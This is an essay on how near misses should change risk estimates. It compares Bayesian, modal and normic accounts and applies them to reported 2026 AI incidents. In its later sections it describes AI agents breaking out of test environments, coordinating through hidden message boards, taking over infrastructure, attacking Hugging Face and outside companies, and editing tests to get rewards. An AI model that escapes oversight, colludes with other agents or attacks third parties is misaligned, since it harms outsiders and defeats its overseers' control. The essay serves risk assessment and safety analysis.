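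If the ratio is above 1, the odds of danger go up, and if it is below 1, they go down. A near miss is therefore evidence of danger exactly when it was more likely to happen if the system is dangerous than if it is safe.

The calculation does not depend on how far the tile landed from her, because a tile from a rotten or a sound roof is as likely to land one metre behind her as ten. On the modal account, the one-metre miss ranks well above the ten-metre miss, but the two are equally good evidence about the roof. Distance is evidence only where dangerous systems tend to leave smaller margins than safe ones. A road junction with a blind corner, for example, will produce more escapes by half a second than one where drivers can see each other.

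A near miss can also be evidence against a danger. Suppose an engineer fears that any failure of a reactor's main pump will melt the core. The pump fails, a backup starts and the core stays cool. The engineer's hypothesis ruled out this outcome, so it is false, even though the main pump now looks less reliable.

### Two safeguards, one of which fails

Most near misses, like the pump failure, contain both bad and good news. To see how the two combine, suppose a harm happens only if safeguard A fails and then safeguard B fails, and that the failures are independent. We first estimate that each fails 1 time in 10, so the risk per attempt is 1/10 × 1/10, or 1%. Then an attempt gets past A, and B stops it.

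How much we should revise the estimates depends on how firmly we held them. Suppose we held each one as firmly as if we had watched ten attempts and seen one failure. We then add each new attempt and each new failure to those counts. After n near misses of this kind, our estimate is (1 + n)/(10 + n) for A and 1/(10 + n) for B. The risk is their product, (1 + n)/(10 + n)².

| Near misses | A's estimated failure rate | B's estimated failure rate | Risk per attempt |
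| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 1.65% |
| 8 | 50% | 5.6% | 2.78% |
| 80 | 90% | 1.1% | 1.00% |
| 200 | 95.7% | 0.5% | 0.46% |

The first near miss nearly doubles our estimate of how often A fails, because we had thought that A rarely failed. It barely changes the estimate for B, because we already expected B to hold nine times in ten. A's failure is more surprising than B's success, so the estimated risk goes up.

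The risk keeps rising with each near miss as long as A's estimated failure rate is below about one half. It peaks after eight near misses, when that rate reaches one half. From then on the risk falls, because A's estimated failure rate can't go above 100% and has little room left to rise, while B's keeps shrinking with each success. After eighty near misses, we estimate that A fails nine times in ten and B fails once in ninety, which brings the risk back to 1%, and any further near misses lower it. Throughout, each near miss raises our estimate of how often attempts get past A and lowers our estimate of how likely harm is when they do.

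The table assumes that A never stops anything. If A had stopped nine other attempts, it would have failed once in ten new attempts, as predicted. Its estimated failure rate would stay at 10%, B's would still fall to 9.1%, and the risk would drop to 0.91%. The same near miss is therefore alarming if it was the only attempt but mildly reassuring if it was one of ten, and outsiders often don't know how many attempts there were.

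### If the safeguards share a weakness

Engineers who assess automatic shutdown systems often face this arrangement, in which either of two channels can stop the plant. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* (probability of failure on demand) warns that an assessor can't simply multiply the two channels' failure rates, because nobody can be certain that the channels fail independently. Designers try to address this by deliberately building the channels differently. According to *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, this seems to make systems more dependable but doesn't make it easier to work out how dependable a particular system is.

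Suppose there is a 1 in 9 chance that a single flaw affects both A and B, perhaps because one team built both on the same mistaken assumption. Each safeguard fails half the time if the flaw is present and 1 time in 20 if it isn't. The overall failure rate of each safeguard is still 1 in 10, but the risk of both failing is already 3% instead of 1%.

Now an attempt gets past A, and B stops it. This near miss has a probability of 0.25 if the flaw exists and 0.0475 if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of about 5.3. The probability of the flaw rises from 11% to 40%, and the risk per attempt rises from 3% to 10%. The estimated failure rate for B rises from 10% to 23%, so we should trust B less than before, even though it stopped this attempt.

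In this version, further near misses only push the risk up towards 25%, because the example allows only for two good safeguards or two bad ones. A more realistic assessor would also consider that A might be bad and B good. Each near miss is 1.9 times as likely in that case as under the shared flaw, so a long enough run would restore confidence in B. The first few near misses would still be much worse news than the simple table suggests.

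Other shared weaknesses disable both safeguards at once, as a power cut might. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, adds a separate term to the risk for these common-cause failures. If A and B each fail independently 1 time in 10 and a power cut disables both in 2% of attempts, the total risk is about 3%. The power cut accounts for 2 percentage points of that, so improving A or B could reduce only the remaining point.

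Near misses are evidence against this sort of weakness, since B would not have held if the power had been off. But it takes many of them to rule it out. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) calculates how many for an assessor who starts with a range of opinions instead of one. If the assessor's most cautious opinion counts for as much as ten past attempts, it takes ten single failures in a row to halve the highest probability of a double failure that the assessor takes seriously.

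### If the attacker is improving

The table also treats the eightieth attempt like the first. If attackers get better, B's early successes are only weak evidence of how B will do against the next attacker. A's early failures remain informative, because a safeguard that let weak attackers through is unlikely to stop strong ones.

Suppose that only B's last ten successes count. After eighty near misses, the estimate for A is still 90%, but the estimate for B is 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 90. The risk is therefore 4.5% and rising towards 5%, whereas in the original table it had returned to 1%. Even this estimate is too low if the next attacker is better than any of the last ten.

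Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that this problem is inherent to AI systems. Unlike a valve, an AI system can discover and exploit weaknesses that nobody knew about, and developers keep retraining and replacing it. Its probability of failure therefore changes over time, so methods that rely on a fixed average time between failures don't suit it.

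### When there are too few accidents to count

If an airline has flown half a million flights without a certain kind of crash, its crash record gives an estimate of zero, which nobody should believe. Precursor analysis makes use of near misses to do better. It splits an accident into a partial failure that happens fairly often and the further steps that would turn the failure into an accident:

accident rate = rate of the partial failure × conditional probability of an accident, given the failure.

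The first number comes from records of near misses, and the second from knowledge of how the system works. Stan Kaplan, an American risk analyst, set out a Bayesian version of the approach in *On the inclusion of precursor and near miss events in quantitative risk assessments* (1990), using the space shuttle as his example. Nuclear regulators score individual events in a similar way.

In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell describes rare maintenance errors on a popular aeroplane that sometimes caused the flaps and slats on the front edge of one wing to drop during flight. No accident had followed, apparently because this had never happened at a critical moment. Her group calculated the probability of a drop during take-off, landing or bad weather, and the airline changed its procedures. Suppose, for illustration, that a drop happens once in 50,000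 flights and that 4% of drops would come at a critical moment. The accident rate is then 1 in 1.25 million flights, which the airline could calculate without waiting for a crash.

Statisticians have tested and extended the idea. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) compared several formulas on simulated data to find which were most suitable for practical use. *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis* (Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri, 2014) combined near-miss data with a hierarchical model, which uses data from similar sites to improve estimates for a site with few records. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) demonstrated a related method on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster.

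The result depends heavily on which partial failure the analyst counts. In 1990 Paté-Cornell and her student Paul Fischbeck estimated that the space shuttle's heat-shield tiles would cause the loss of a shuttle about once in 1,000 flights. Their evidence included tiles that technicians had found to be badly glued. NASA thought the figure was too high and had a contractor redo the work. The contractor counted tiles that had come off in flight. Only one had done so in 68 flights, and the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, the estimate rose back to about 1 in 1,000.

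Paté-Cornell concludes that the contractor picked the wrong precursor. Her conclusion is supported by the fact that two events were enough to triple the estimate, which means it was never firm. Lost tiles were closer to disaster than badly glued tiles, but they were so rare that counting them had much the same problem as counting disasters. A modal ranking would put lost tiles first, but a statistician learns more from badly glued tiles because they are more common.

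In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth after debris struck its left wing at launch. The 1990 report had warned about debris from the fuel tank, but the debris seems to have first hit the wing's reinforced carbon edge, which Paté-Cornell says she had generally not examined. Precursor analysis can assign a probability only to routes to disaster that someone has thought of.

### From seconds to a crash rate

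Traffic engineers can often measure how close near misses came to being collisions, as well as count them. One measure is the time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Another is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation* uses this second measure and treats a value of zero or less as a collision.

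Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, turns such measurements into an accident rate by estimating how often a quantity will reach values more extreme than most, or even all, of those on record. For example, an engineer films a junction for some weeks, divides the film into hours and keeps the smallest gap from each hour. The theory predicts the general shape of the distribution of these hourly extremes, much as a bell curve describes the averages of large samples. The engineer fits a curve of that shape to the data and uses it to estimate how often the smallest gap should reach zero. *Extreme Value Analysis* calls this a robust way to estimate probabilities at the far end of a distribution of crash margins.

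In the simplest version the curve has two settings, the typical smallest gap m and the spread s. The probability of a crash in any hour is:

1 − exp(−exp(−m/s)),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the smallest gap in an hour is typically 2 seconds and the spread is 0.25 seconds, the formula predicts one crash in about 3,000 hours, or every four months. If the spread is 0.2 seconds, it predicts one crash in about 22,000 hours, or every two and a half years. An error of a twentieth of a second in the spread thus changes the predicted crash rate sevenfold.

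The method has had some success despite this. *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation* compared its predictions with historical crash counts and found a promising relationship. *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory* applied the method to overtaking, estimating the probability of head-on collisions without crash records, from how close drivers came to oncoming vehicles. But Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near-misses to real-time COR*, criticised existing models for oversimplifying the angles at which vehicles collide, ignoring collisions with roadside objects and missing differences between stretches of road.

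The method also assumes that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss. This is reasonable for drivers who brake a little too late but wrong for drivers who fall asleep, because the gaps left by a thousand alert drivers can't be used to estimate how many others are asleep.

A crash avoided by half a second is a good example of modal closeness, and here closeness helps us estimate a probability. But one such escape doesn't give us a crash rate. The engineer needs data on hundreds of other gaps, most of them wide, to know whether a half-second gap is rare at that junction or happens every afternoon. Nobody has a scale like seconds for AI near misses. We can list the steps that were missing when AISI's agent offered its malicious code to a software project, but we have no common unit for measuring a maintainer's approval and a new release.

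### Can decisions do without probabilities?

*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* argues that even if we could measure modal closeness perfectly, we shouldn't base decisions on it or on the normic account, because the modal and normic accounts both handle uncertainty and change badly.

According to the argument from uncertainty, we need to know more to apply the modal account than the probabilistic one. We have to compare an outcome with other possibilities and with the actual world to judge how close it is, and we are often unsure about both. On this argument, we can judge its probability by considering only the outcome itself, and a rough range is enough. This seems right about hidden facts such as asbestos, but less so about near misses like the falling tile, where it is obvious how close the outcome was but hard to give even a rough range for its probability.

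The argument from change concerns outcomes that would transform the world. A transformed world is by definition very unlike ours, so the modal account would have to rate every such outcome as a low risk. According to the manuscript, people who worry about an AI catastrophe would hardly accept that it is improbable merely because the world would look so different afterwards. But Pritchard need not count the aftermath. His verdict on Bomb 1 shows that he considers how much has to change to bring the event about. A war that starts with a faulty switch could therefore be modally close no matter how much it destroyed.

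The manuscript makes a further argument that is harder to answer. If two risks are equally probable and equally bad, but one is modally much more distant, the modal account counts the distant one as smaller. If the difference in distance is large enough, the distant risk still counts as smaller when it would kill 101 people instead of 100, and someone who follows the modal account will choose to face it. If both risks have a probability of 1 in 1,000, that person accepts an average of 0.101 deaths per choice when 0.1 was available. Over many such choices, the policy kills more people with no benefit in return.

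Yang's choice between two precautions led to the same verdict, and a defender of the modal account seems able to avoid it only by agreeing that known probabilities take priority. The manuscript still allows for modal and normic notions outside decision-making, for example in explaining how ordinary people perceive risk.

### Are the probabilities only guesses?

The argument about 101 deaths depends on knowing the probabilities. A critic can say that we don't know them for an event that has never happened, so we are guessing, and that putting the guess into a formula makes it look more precise than it is.

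*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) notes that when nobody has observed an event, the estimate is highly sensitive to the prior, the opinion the assessor started with. The prior also matters in the two-safeguard example. Suppose a second assessor also thinks that A and B each fail 1 time in 10, but holds this view as firmly as if it came from a hundred attempts instead of ten. One near miss raises her estimate of the risk only from 1% to 1.08%. Her estimate peaks after eighty near misses, when the first assessor's is already back to 1%, and returns to 1% only after eight hundred.

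A third assessor has no idea how often the safeguards fail, so she treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this as a common approach in safety work. Under this approach, the estimated failure rate is (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), which is one half before any trials. The third assessor therefore starts with a risk of 25%, and a single near miss lowers it to 22%. All three assessors watched the same event and applied the same rule, but they disagree on whether the danger went up or down.

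All three do agree, however, that A fails more often than they had supposed and that B fails less often. They differ in how worried they were to begin with, which Bayes' rule keeps separate from the likelihood ratio. People who can't agree on the probability of a catastrophe may still agree that a particular event was five times as likely if a safeguard was broken. This helps only when they can estimate the likelihood ratio. That estimate may be partly a guess, but engineers can often improve it by running the safeguard many times and counting how often it fails, which they can't do with a catastrophe.

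Doing without a prior doesn't avoid the problem either. In AISI's 44 runs with the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents took no actions outside the exercise. Dividing failures by trials gives a rate of zero, which amounts to guessing that such actions can never happen. The third assessor's formula gives 1 in 46, or about 2%. That estimate is crude because it lumps five different models together, but it is a more sensible basis for deciding whether to leave an internet connection open.

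Researchers who want to apply probabilistic risk assessment to AI mostly accept that they can't get exact figures. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place each likelihood and severity in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. The robotics study uses a related method that needs only partial prior knowledge, such as the probability that a failure rate falls within certain ranges, and gives an interval instead of a single number.

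Broad bands avoid the false precision of decimal places, but they can hide what assessors could learn from a near miss. If one band runs from 1% to 10%, the rise from 1% to 2.8% in the two-safeguard table stays inside it, and the assessor would report the same band before and after eight near misses. The written assumptions may therefore matter more than the band. An assessor who has recorded that "A and B fail independently" or "A rarely fails" can see which assumption the near miss has put in doubt.

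In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose mapping the steps from a hazard to a harm, estimating the probability of each step, and revising the estimates as test results and incidents come in. Where data are missing, they would question experts in a structured way and check how accurate those experts' past estimates were. They criticize most public attempts to quantify AI risk for measuring only what a model can do, which is just one input to a risk estimate. They also find that published work tends to overlook how one step's probability depends on another's, the same omission that made the risk in the two-safeguard example look like 1% when it was 3%.

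None of this assigns a probability to a route that nobody has imagined. Early risk assessments of the space shuttle identified only a small fraction of the risk that was later discovered. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample margin for such surprises, but its size is again a matter of judgement.

The industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed, from nuclear power to finance, all combine estimates of risk with firm requirements for events they regard as unacceptable. These requirements don't depend on estimates of how often the events would occur. Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI but acknowledge that no one can yet give strong guarantees about today's models, because developers train them on data instead of specifying their workings by hand.

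## How would each account classify the AI near misses of 2026?

On 12 May 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in shared storage asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. No harm followed, and none was close, so the note would rank near the bottom of any list of dangerous events on either account of risk. But two months later, agents were using the same kind of note to organise the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

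We rank an event by how near or how likely the harm was, but how much we learn from it depends on how much it should change what we believe about the system. The note ranked low, but OpenAI should have learned a good deal from it, because it showed that agents meant to work alone might try to find one another. By contrast, when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs, the fourth run was as dangerous as the first, but anyone who had read the first three would have learned little from it.

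Pritchard built the modal account for ranking. It has no rule for how much an event should change anyone's opinion, so a modal theorist who wants one has to add Bayes' rule or something like it. The probabilistic account does both tasks, using the conditional probability of harm for ranking and the likelihood ratio for updating opinions. The comparison should start with ranking, because rejecting the modal account for failing at a task it wasn't designed for would be unfair.

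### Three cases, two rankings

For each case, the table lists one harm and what else that harm would have required, given what the agents actually did.

| Case and harm | What would have had to differ | How probable the harm was | Modal account | Probabilistic account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI: a public software project accepts malicious code | One maintainer says yes | Under 1% for a fresh run; perhaps 25% once the agent had submitted the code | Very close | Low risk per run, high once under way |
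| Anthropic: a malicious package infects thousands of machines | The fictional exercise uses a package name that many real people type | Unknown, but someone could estimate it by checking the names in other exercises | Close | Undecided until someone checks |
| OpenAI: altered files reach people who download from Hugging Face | The agents aim at users as well as at the scorer, and their changes get into a release | Low, given what the agents wanted; nobody has a figure | Further off | Low probability, but possibly the largest risk once severity counts |

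AISI's case is the easiest for the modal account to classify. If we hold fixed the submitted code and the invented reviewers, and vary only how carefully the maintainer reads, one careless approval would be enough to cause the harm. On the probabilistic account, the risk from a fresh run was below 1%, because only one run in 122 led to this attempt. The risk once the code had been submitted, 25%, is a much rougher estimate. It is based on the two people known to have dealt with the code, neither of whom trusted it. An assessor who starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible would, after two trials with no failures, estimate the chance of failure at 1 in 4. Another ten suspicious readers would lower that estimate to 1 in 14 but would not change the modal verdict.

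In Anthropic's case, the package's obscure name helped limit the spread. A different name in a fictional document would be a very small change, so the modal account counts the larger harm as close. The probability of that harm depends on how often such exercises include names that real people use. This was a lucky escape if one in five exercises does, but not if only one in five thousand does.

How the modal account classifies OpenAI's case depends on what we hold fixed about the agents. If we keep the aim that METR identified, understanding the scorer, then in the nearest world with poisoned downloads the agents also have another goal, and a change gets past Hugging Face's staff and into a release. That puts the harm further away than in the other two cases. But a security officer worried about criminals running similar agents would hold the agents' access fixed and vary their aim, and would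 find the harm much closer. Both are reasonable ways to apply the modal account, but to different questions.

Severity can also reverse the order. The modal account provides no way to weigh how distant a harm was against how much damage it would have done. On the probabilistic account, if poisoned downloads from Hugging Face would do a thousand times as much damage as one compromised software project, they need only be a thousandth as probable to count as an equal risk. OpenAI's case could therefore rank last on the modal account and first on the probabilistic one.

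### Where the accounts agree and where they part

The accounts agree on how to classify the case of Anthropic's internal research model, which ended its own attack on a real company. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record of that attack, it continued the attack most of the time. Further damage was close, because the same model in the same position only had to continue, and such damage was also more likely than not.

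They probably also agree about the trusted component that agents replaced in OpenAI's internal store. OpenAI's systems could have fetched and run the agents' version automatically if they had started or restarted a target machine that used the component. Restarting a machine is a small change and a common event. The harm would have been modest, though, because the agents were only trying to control the target in their own exercise.

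The accounts can disagree about the attempt on the software project in AISI's tests, which was rare per run but one small change from harm. Other events are common in tests but many changes from harm in ordinary use. In simulated hacking exercises, for example, Järviniemi and colleagues saw Mythos 5 try to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs. For this to hurt someone in ordinary use, a customer would have to set the model a similar task, the filters would have to miss it, and any automatic reviewer would have to let the action through. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

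The modal account ranks the first event well above the second, and at first the probabilistic account seems to agree. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 10,000 resembles a hacking exercise, that the model attacks in 60% of those sessions, that the filters miss 1 attack in 100, and that a reviewer misses 1 in 10 of the attacks that get past the filters. The chance of harm in a session is then 0.0001 × 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 6 in 100 million, far below the risk in one of AISI's runs.

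The order changes when we count sessions. A billion sessions with those odds would produce about 60 harmful attacks, whereas AISI's 122 runs produced one serious attempt, which failed. The number of attempts greatly affects how many people get hurt, even though it doesn't change how far away the nearest harmful world is. The figure of 60 also assumes that the filters and the reviewer fail independently. If the same misleading reasoning fools both, there could be up to ten times as many attacks.

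### What kind of claim is each side making?

The public argument over these incidents has been confusing partly because participants are making different kinds of claims. OpenAI called its case an outlier that involved a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events it named were impossible tasks in the test, models that kept going for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assigned goal. "Rare" is a claim about probability, while "unexpected" is about what OpenAI's staff believed. "Confluence" is about how many things had to come together, which sounds like a claim about modal distance. But on the strict modal account, the attack itself can't be a remote possibility, because anything that happens is at distance zero. At most, OpenAI could use the account to argue that a repeat is remote.

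Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, took the opposite view. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quoted Cotra as writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that starts with agents taking over the AI company. Cotra measured progress from the reward hacking of six months earlier, in which single agents got good scores in ways their designers hadn't intended, such as editing the tests. The measures were the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their goals were and how much they deceived.

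This is a claim about distance, and people who read it as a 50% chance of takeover have misread it. A thief who has the first two digits of a four-digit code is half way to opening the lock, by one natural measure. The chance of guessing the rest is still only 1 in 100, though it was 1 in 10,000 before the thief had any digits. Being half way is therefore compatible with a risk that is small but a hundred times larger than it was.

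The comparison with a lock assumes that the remaining steps are like the ones already taken, but in a takeover they may not be. Cotra's route requires agents to recruit newer models and compromise the systems that would detect them, while people keep handing over more of the company's work. Some of those steps depend on what people do, and people may react to the first half by making the second half harder. The modal account can't settle this, because it orders worlds but doesn't define a halfway point. Cotra also forecast that agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation of their own inside an AI company within six months. That is an ordinary probability claim, and by March 2027 people should have a better idea of whether it was right.

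Platformer also reported a related point from the writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI, and Patel noted that public evidence didn't rule out that they had then established lasting copies of themselves there. He doubted that they had, but found it crazy that it "could have totally happened". "Could" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. It can mean that, for all the public knows, the agents did copy themselves, which is a remark about missing evidence. It can also mean that little would have had to differ for them to do so, which is modal closeness. Even if a thorough search of OpenAI's systems showed that the agents had made no copies, they might still have come close in this second sense.

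A third group blames the tests. *News Analysis* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted Andrew Soltan, a researcher at Oxford, as saying that a breakout had happened only because testers had intentionally turned off the guardrails. It also quoted Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London. In the view of Gkoutzis, a company had failed to contain its own test and then benefited from a warning that also served as advertising. O'Brien's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* (2026) attributed the breakouts to flawed evaluations rather than rogue models. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, since they had open internet access and no filters against hacking.

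There is good evidence for Soltan's claim about what would have happened with the guardrails in place. OpenAI later reran its exercise with the standing instructions and software of its products, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But even if removing the guardrails was necessary for the attack, it may not have been enough to cause it. AISI removed the same protections for all seven models it tested, yet five of them never left the exercise in a combined 44 runs. If those five had left it as often as Mythos 5 did, in nine of 43 runs, the chance of seeing no such cases would have been about 1 in 30,000.

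That figure is too low, because the nine runs weren't all independent. If only three were independent, the chance rises to about 4%. The faulty prompts may also have been unevenly spread, and some of the five models may have been less able to attack. Still, it is hard to explain the difference by the set-up alone. AISI has looked into both its own security and the model's conduct.

Willison claims that an attack was likely given the set-up. On the probabilistic account, this makes the near miss worse, though people may hear it as reassurance. The claim also shows why the same event teaches different people different amounts. Willison expected the attack and had little to learn from it. The likelihood ratio was far from 1 for AISI, which had not thought it clearly necessary to tell models with safety training to leave strangers alone, and admits it did not anticipate how severe the behaviour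 would be.

Gkoutzis's remark about advertising concerns companies' motives. If they gain from looking dangerous, we should be slower to believe what they disclose about their models' abilities. This matters less for the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI did.

O'Brien contrasts flawed evaluations with rogue models. Each side has a point, and the practical disagreement is about what to fix first. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra says that securing test environments is a "losing battle" if developers do nothing else, since more capable agents with the same motives will find new holes. This is a forecast about how fast attackers and defences improve, so nobody can test it by asking whether a better barrier would have stopped the agents of July.

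### How rare was the confluence?

We can check the word "rare" against OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercise's 898 tasks (22%), despite many attempts. Some of those may just be very hard, but the exercise's creators had warned that a fraction might be impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and if only ten each got a random task, the chance that at least one got a never-solved task would be about 92%.

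The unsolved tasks also seem to have caused the trouble. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents mostly didn't need the board if their task was solvable, but those with hopeless tasks looked for another way and found one.

OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be highly persistent. It also gave some agents far more room to reason than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. Agents could become more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

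Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an improvised message board in the same exercise, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the shared service that hosted the board. It shut the service down, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had built a new board using another method.

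None of the three ingredients was rare, and they weren't independent. An impossible task gave a persistent model a reason to search its surroundings, and the search led it to the messages. The word "confluence" suggests they met by chance, which would be much less likely. Three unrelated things that each occur 1 time in 10 all occur together 1 time in 1,000, but if the first tends to bring about the other two, they may occur together nearly 1 time in 10.

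OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that the model probed infrastructure outside its task increasingly often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. An average over all of training would therefore understate how often the finished model was likely to do these things. OpenAI explains that training sometimes rewarded such conduct, which strengthened it.

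The word "rare" is still partly accurate. About 1,200 of at least 20,000 agents joined the board, or at most 6%, and an attack on this scale had not happened before. The figures for the industry depend heavily on the reference class. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records, many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found seven runs with intrusions of this severity. That is about one in 69 million, compared with about one in five for Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise.

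Counting incidents instead of runs makes it hard to describe the Hugging Face attack as an isolated oddity. According to The Decoder, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists two further disclosures in September, one from OpenAI and one from Google, whose models had hacked three companies' systems in May. These cases vary a lot in seriousness, and without a total number of runs they don't give a rate. OpenAI's figures show at most that the attack was rare per agent. Some attempt of this kind was to be expected when a company was going to run that exercise, with those models, tens of thousands of times.

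### When some harm is statistically certain

If rare events are bound to happen to someone who acts often enough, a low probability per act seems a poor defence. Helmreich and Pritchard base a legal argument on this in *Against the Odds*. American courts often assess negligence with a formula named after Judge Learned Hand, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Someone who skips a precaution has still taken due care if its burden is greater than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

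Helmreich and Pritchard think Hand's test fails for large organisations. They imagine a bus company whose brakes fail only in a combination of weather conditions that affects at most one ride in 10,000. Safer brakes would cost so much that the company passes Hand's test without them. Suppose the company also secretly hopes for the occasional crash, because crashes drive customers to its more expensive car service. The probabilities and costs for the buses haven't changed, so it still passes, although it is plainly taking no care to avoid hurting people.

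Helmreich and Pritchard propose to judge due care modally. Suppose a bus company can buy one of two improvements at the same price: a brake that fails in only half of the dangerous weather, or a warning system that detects such weather and brings the bus safely to a stop. The warning system will occasionally break down, perhaps leaving just as many accidents as the brake would. Helmreich and Pritchard say that only the warning system reduces the risk, because a crash would then require a malfunction, and people would ask what went wrong, whereas the brake is already expected to fail in some bad weather.

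Unlike the strict version, this version of the modal account accepts that a modally distant harm can still happen, as long as it comes as a surprise that calls for investigation. This makes it very close to the normic account. It also suits AI testing, because it adds the condition that once failures settle into a predictable pattern, they no longer count as distant and the organisation has to change its precautions again.

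AI laboratories run their agents often enough for the argument to apply. If an agent does something terrible in one run in a million, a laboratory that performs a million runs has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and one that performs five million has a 99% chance. By the modal standard, AISI's July set-up was deficient whatever the rate, because only the models' own training could stop an agent from reaching a stranger's software project. AISI has since promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, which resemble the warning system more than the better brake.

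OpenAI's case is less clear. It had a barrier designed to keep agents off the internet, so an escape at first counted as a malfunction, but it is hard to say when malfunctions became a pattern. If we describe the earlier events as "agents exploited this particular flaw", OpenAI had repaired the flaw before it restarted the tests, and the next escape was a new surprise. If we describe them as "agents got out through the shared service", it was at least the second time, and OpenAI should have removed the service, which it did only after the attack. Helmreich and Pritchard give no rule for choosing between the descriptions, so their standard needs something like a reference class after all. The second description seems better here because agents, unlike the weather, search for flaws, and closing one hole leaves them free to look for another.

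Someone who judges danger by probability can accept most of this without accepting the modal account. The easiest reply is to measure the risk over many runs instead of one. A risk of one in a million per run sounds negligible, but it amounts to a 63% chance of at least one occurrence in a million runs, and a regulator can ask for that figure instead. The company that hopes for crashes deserves blame for its intentions, but its passengers are in no more danger than those of an otherwise identical company that regrets every crash. Helmreich and Pritchard have shown that probability doesn't measure how much someone cares, but it was never meant to measure that.

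The warning system may also be the worse choice if it is unreliable. If it fails in 60% of the dangerous weather, it leaves six crashes in every 100,000 rides, while the better brake leaves five. A company that still chose the warning system would injure more people so that it could call each injury a malfunction. Helmreich and Pritchard admit that lowering the odds may sometimes do less harm than reducing modal risk, which they don't claim is always morally best.

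Even so, a probabilist has their own reason to favour safeguards that are supposed to stop the harm altogether. When such a safeguard fails, the failure stands out and engineers can trace it, whereas a crash within the expected rate may prompt no inquiry. If investigations lead to repairs, the warning system may start out slightly worse than the better brake but overtake it within a few years. This benefit depends on someone investigating. On 27 June, an alarm worked and OpenAI's staff traced it to the right exercise, but they let the run continue.

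## What does a near miss show about a capability nobody had measured?

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes ten attempts by an Anthropic model to take over a simulated company network. Three succeeded, and no earlier model had succeeded even once. Despite the seven failures, we would still say that the model can take over such a network. The same model failed on a second simulated network, which included industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

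Like those three successes, a near miss may be the first time anyone sees a model do a certain thing. It would then reveal a latent capability, which is something a model can do that testing has not yet shown.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

Watching a woman swim a mile once is enough to show that she can. "She can swim a mile" means roughly that there are conditions in which she would do it if she tried, so no number of failures quite refutes it. To show that she can't, we would have to rule out that she was tired, cold or bored each time she stopped early.

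Capability is therefore a modal notion, since it concerns what would happen in suitable conditions. The woman keeps her ability while crossing a desert, where she will never use it and no record of her behaviour would reveal it. This favours modal reasoning, which also avoids a problem here that it has with risk. On the modal account of risk, whatever happens is at distance zero, so every freak accident counts as a high risk. For capability that is nearly the right result, because anything a model has done was possible for it.

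Risk and capability still differ. On the modal account, risk depends on how close the nearest world where the harm happens is to ours, while a capability can depend on conditions very unlike the present ones. It is also possible to hit a bullseye blindfolded without any skill at darts.

### What having a capability involves

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A model counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that it was aiming at the task. Its attempts must reliably succeed across tasks of that kind under at least one set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of generating answers.

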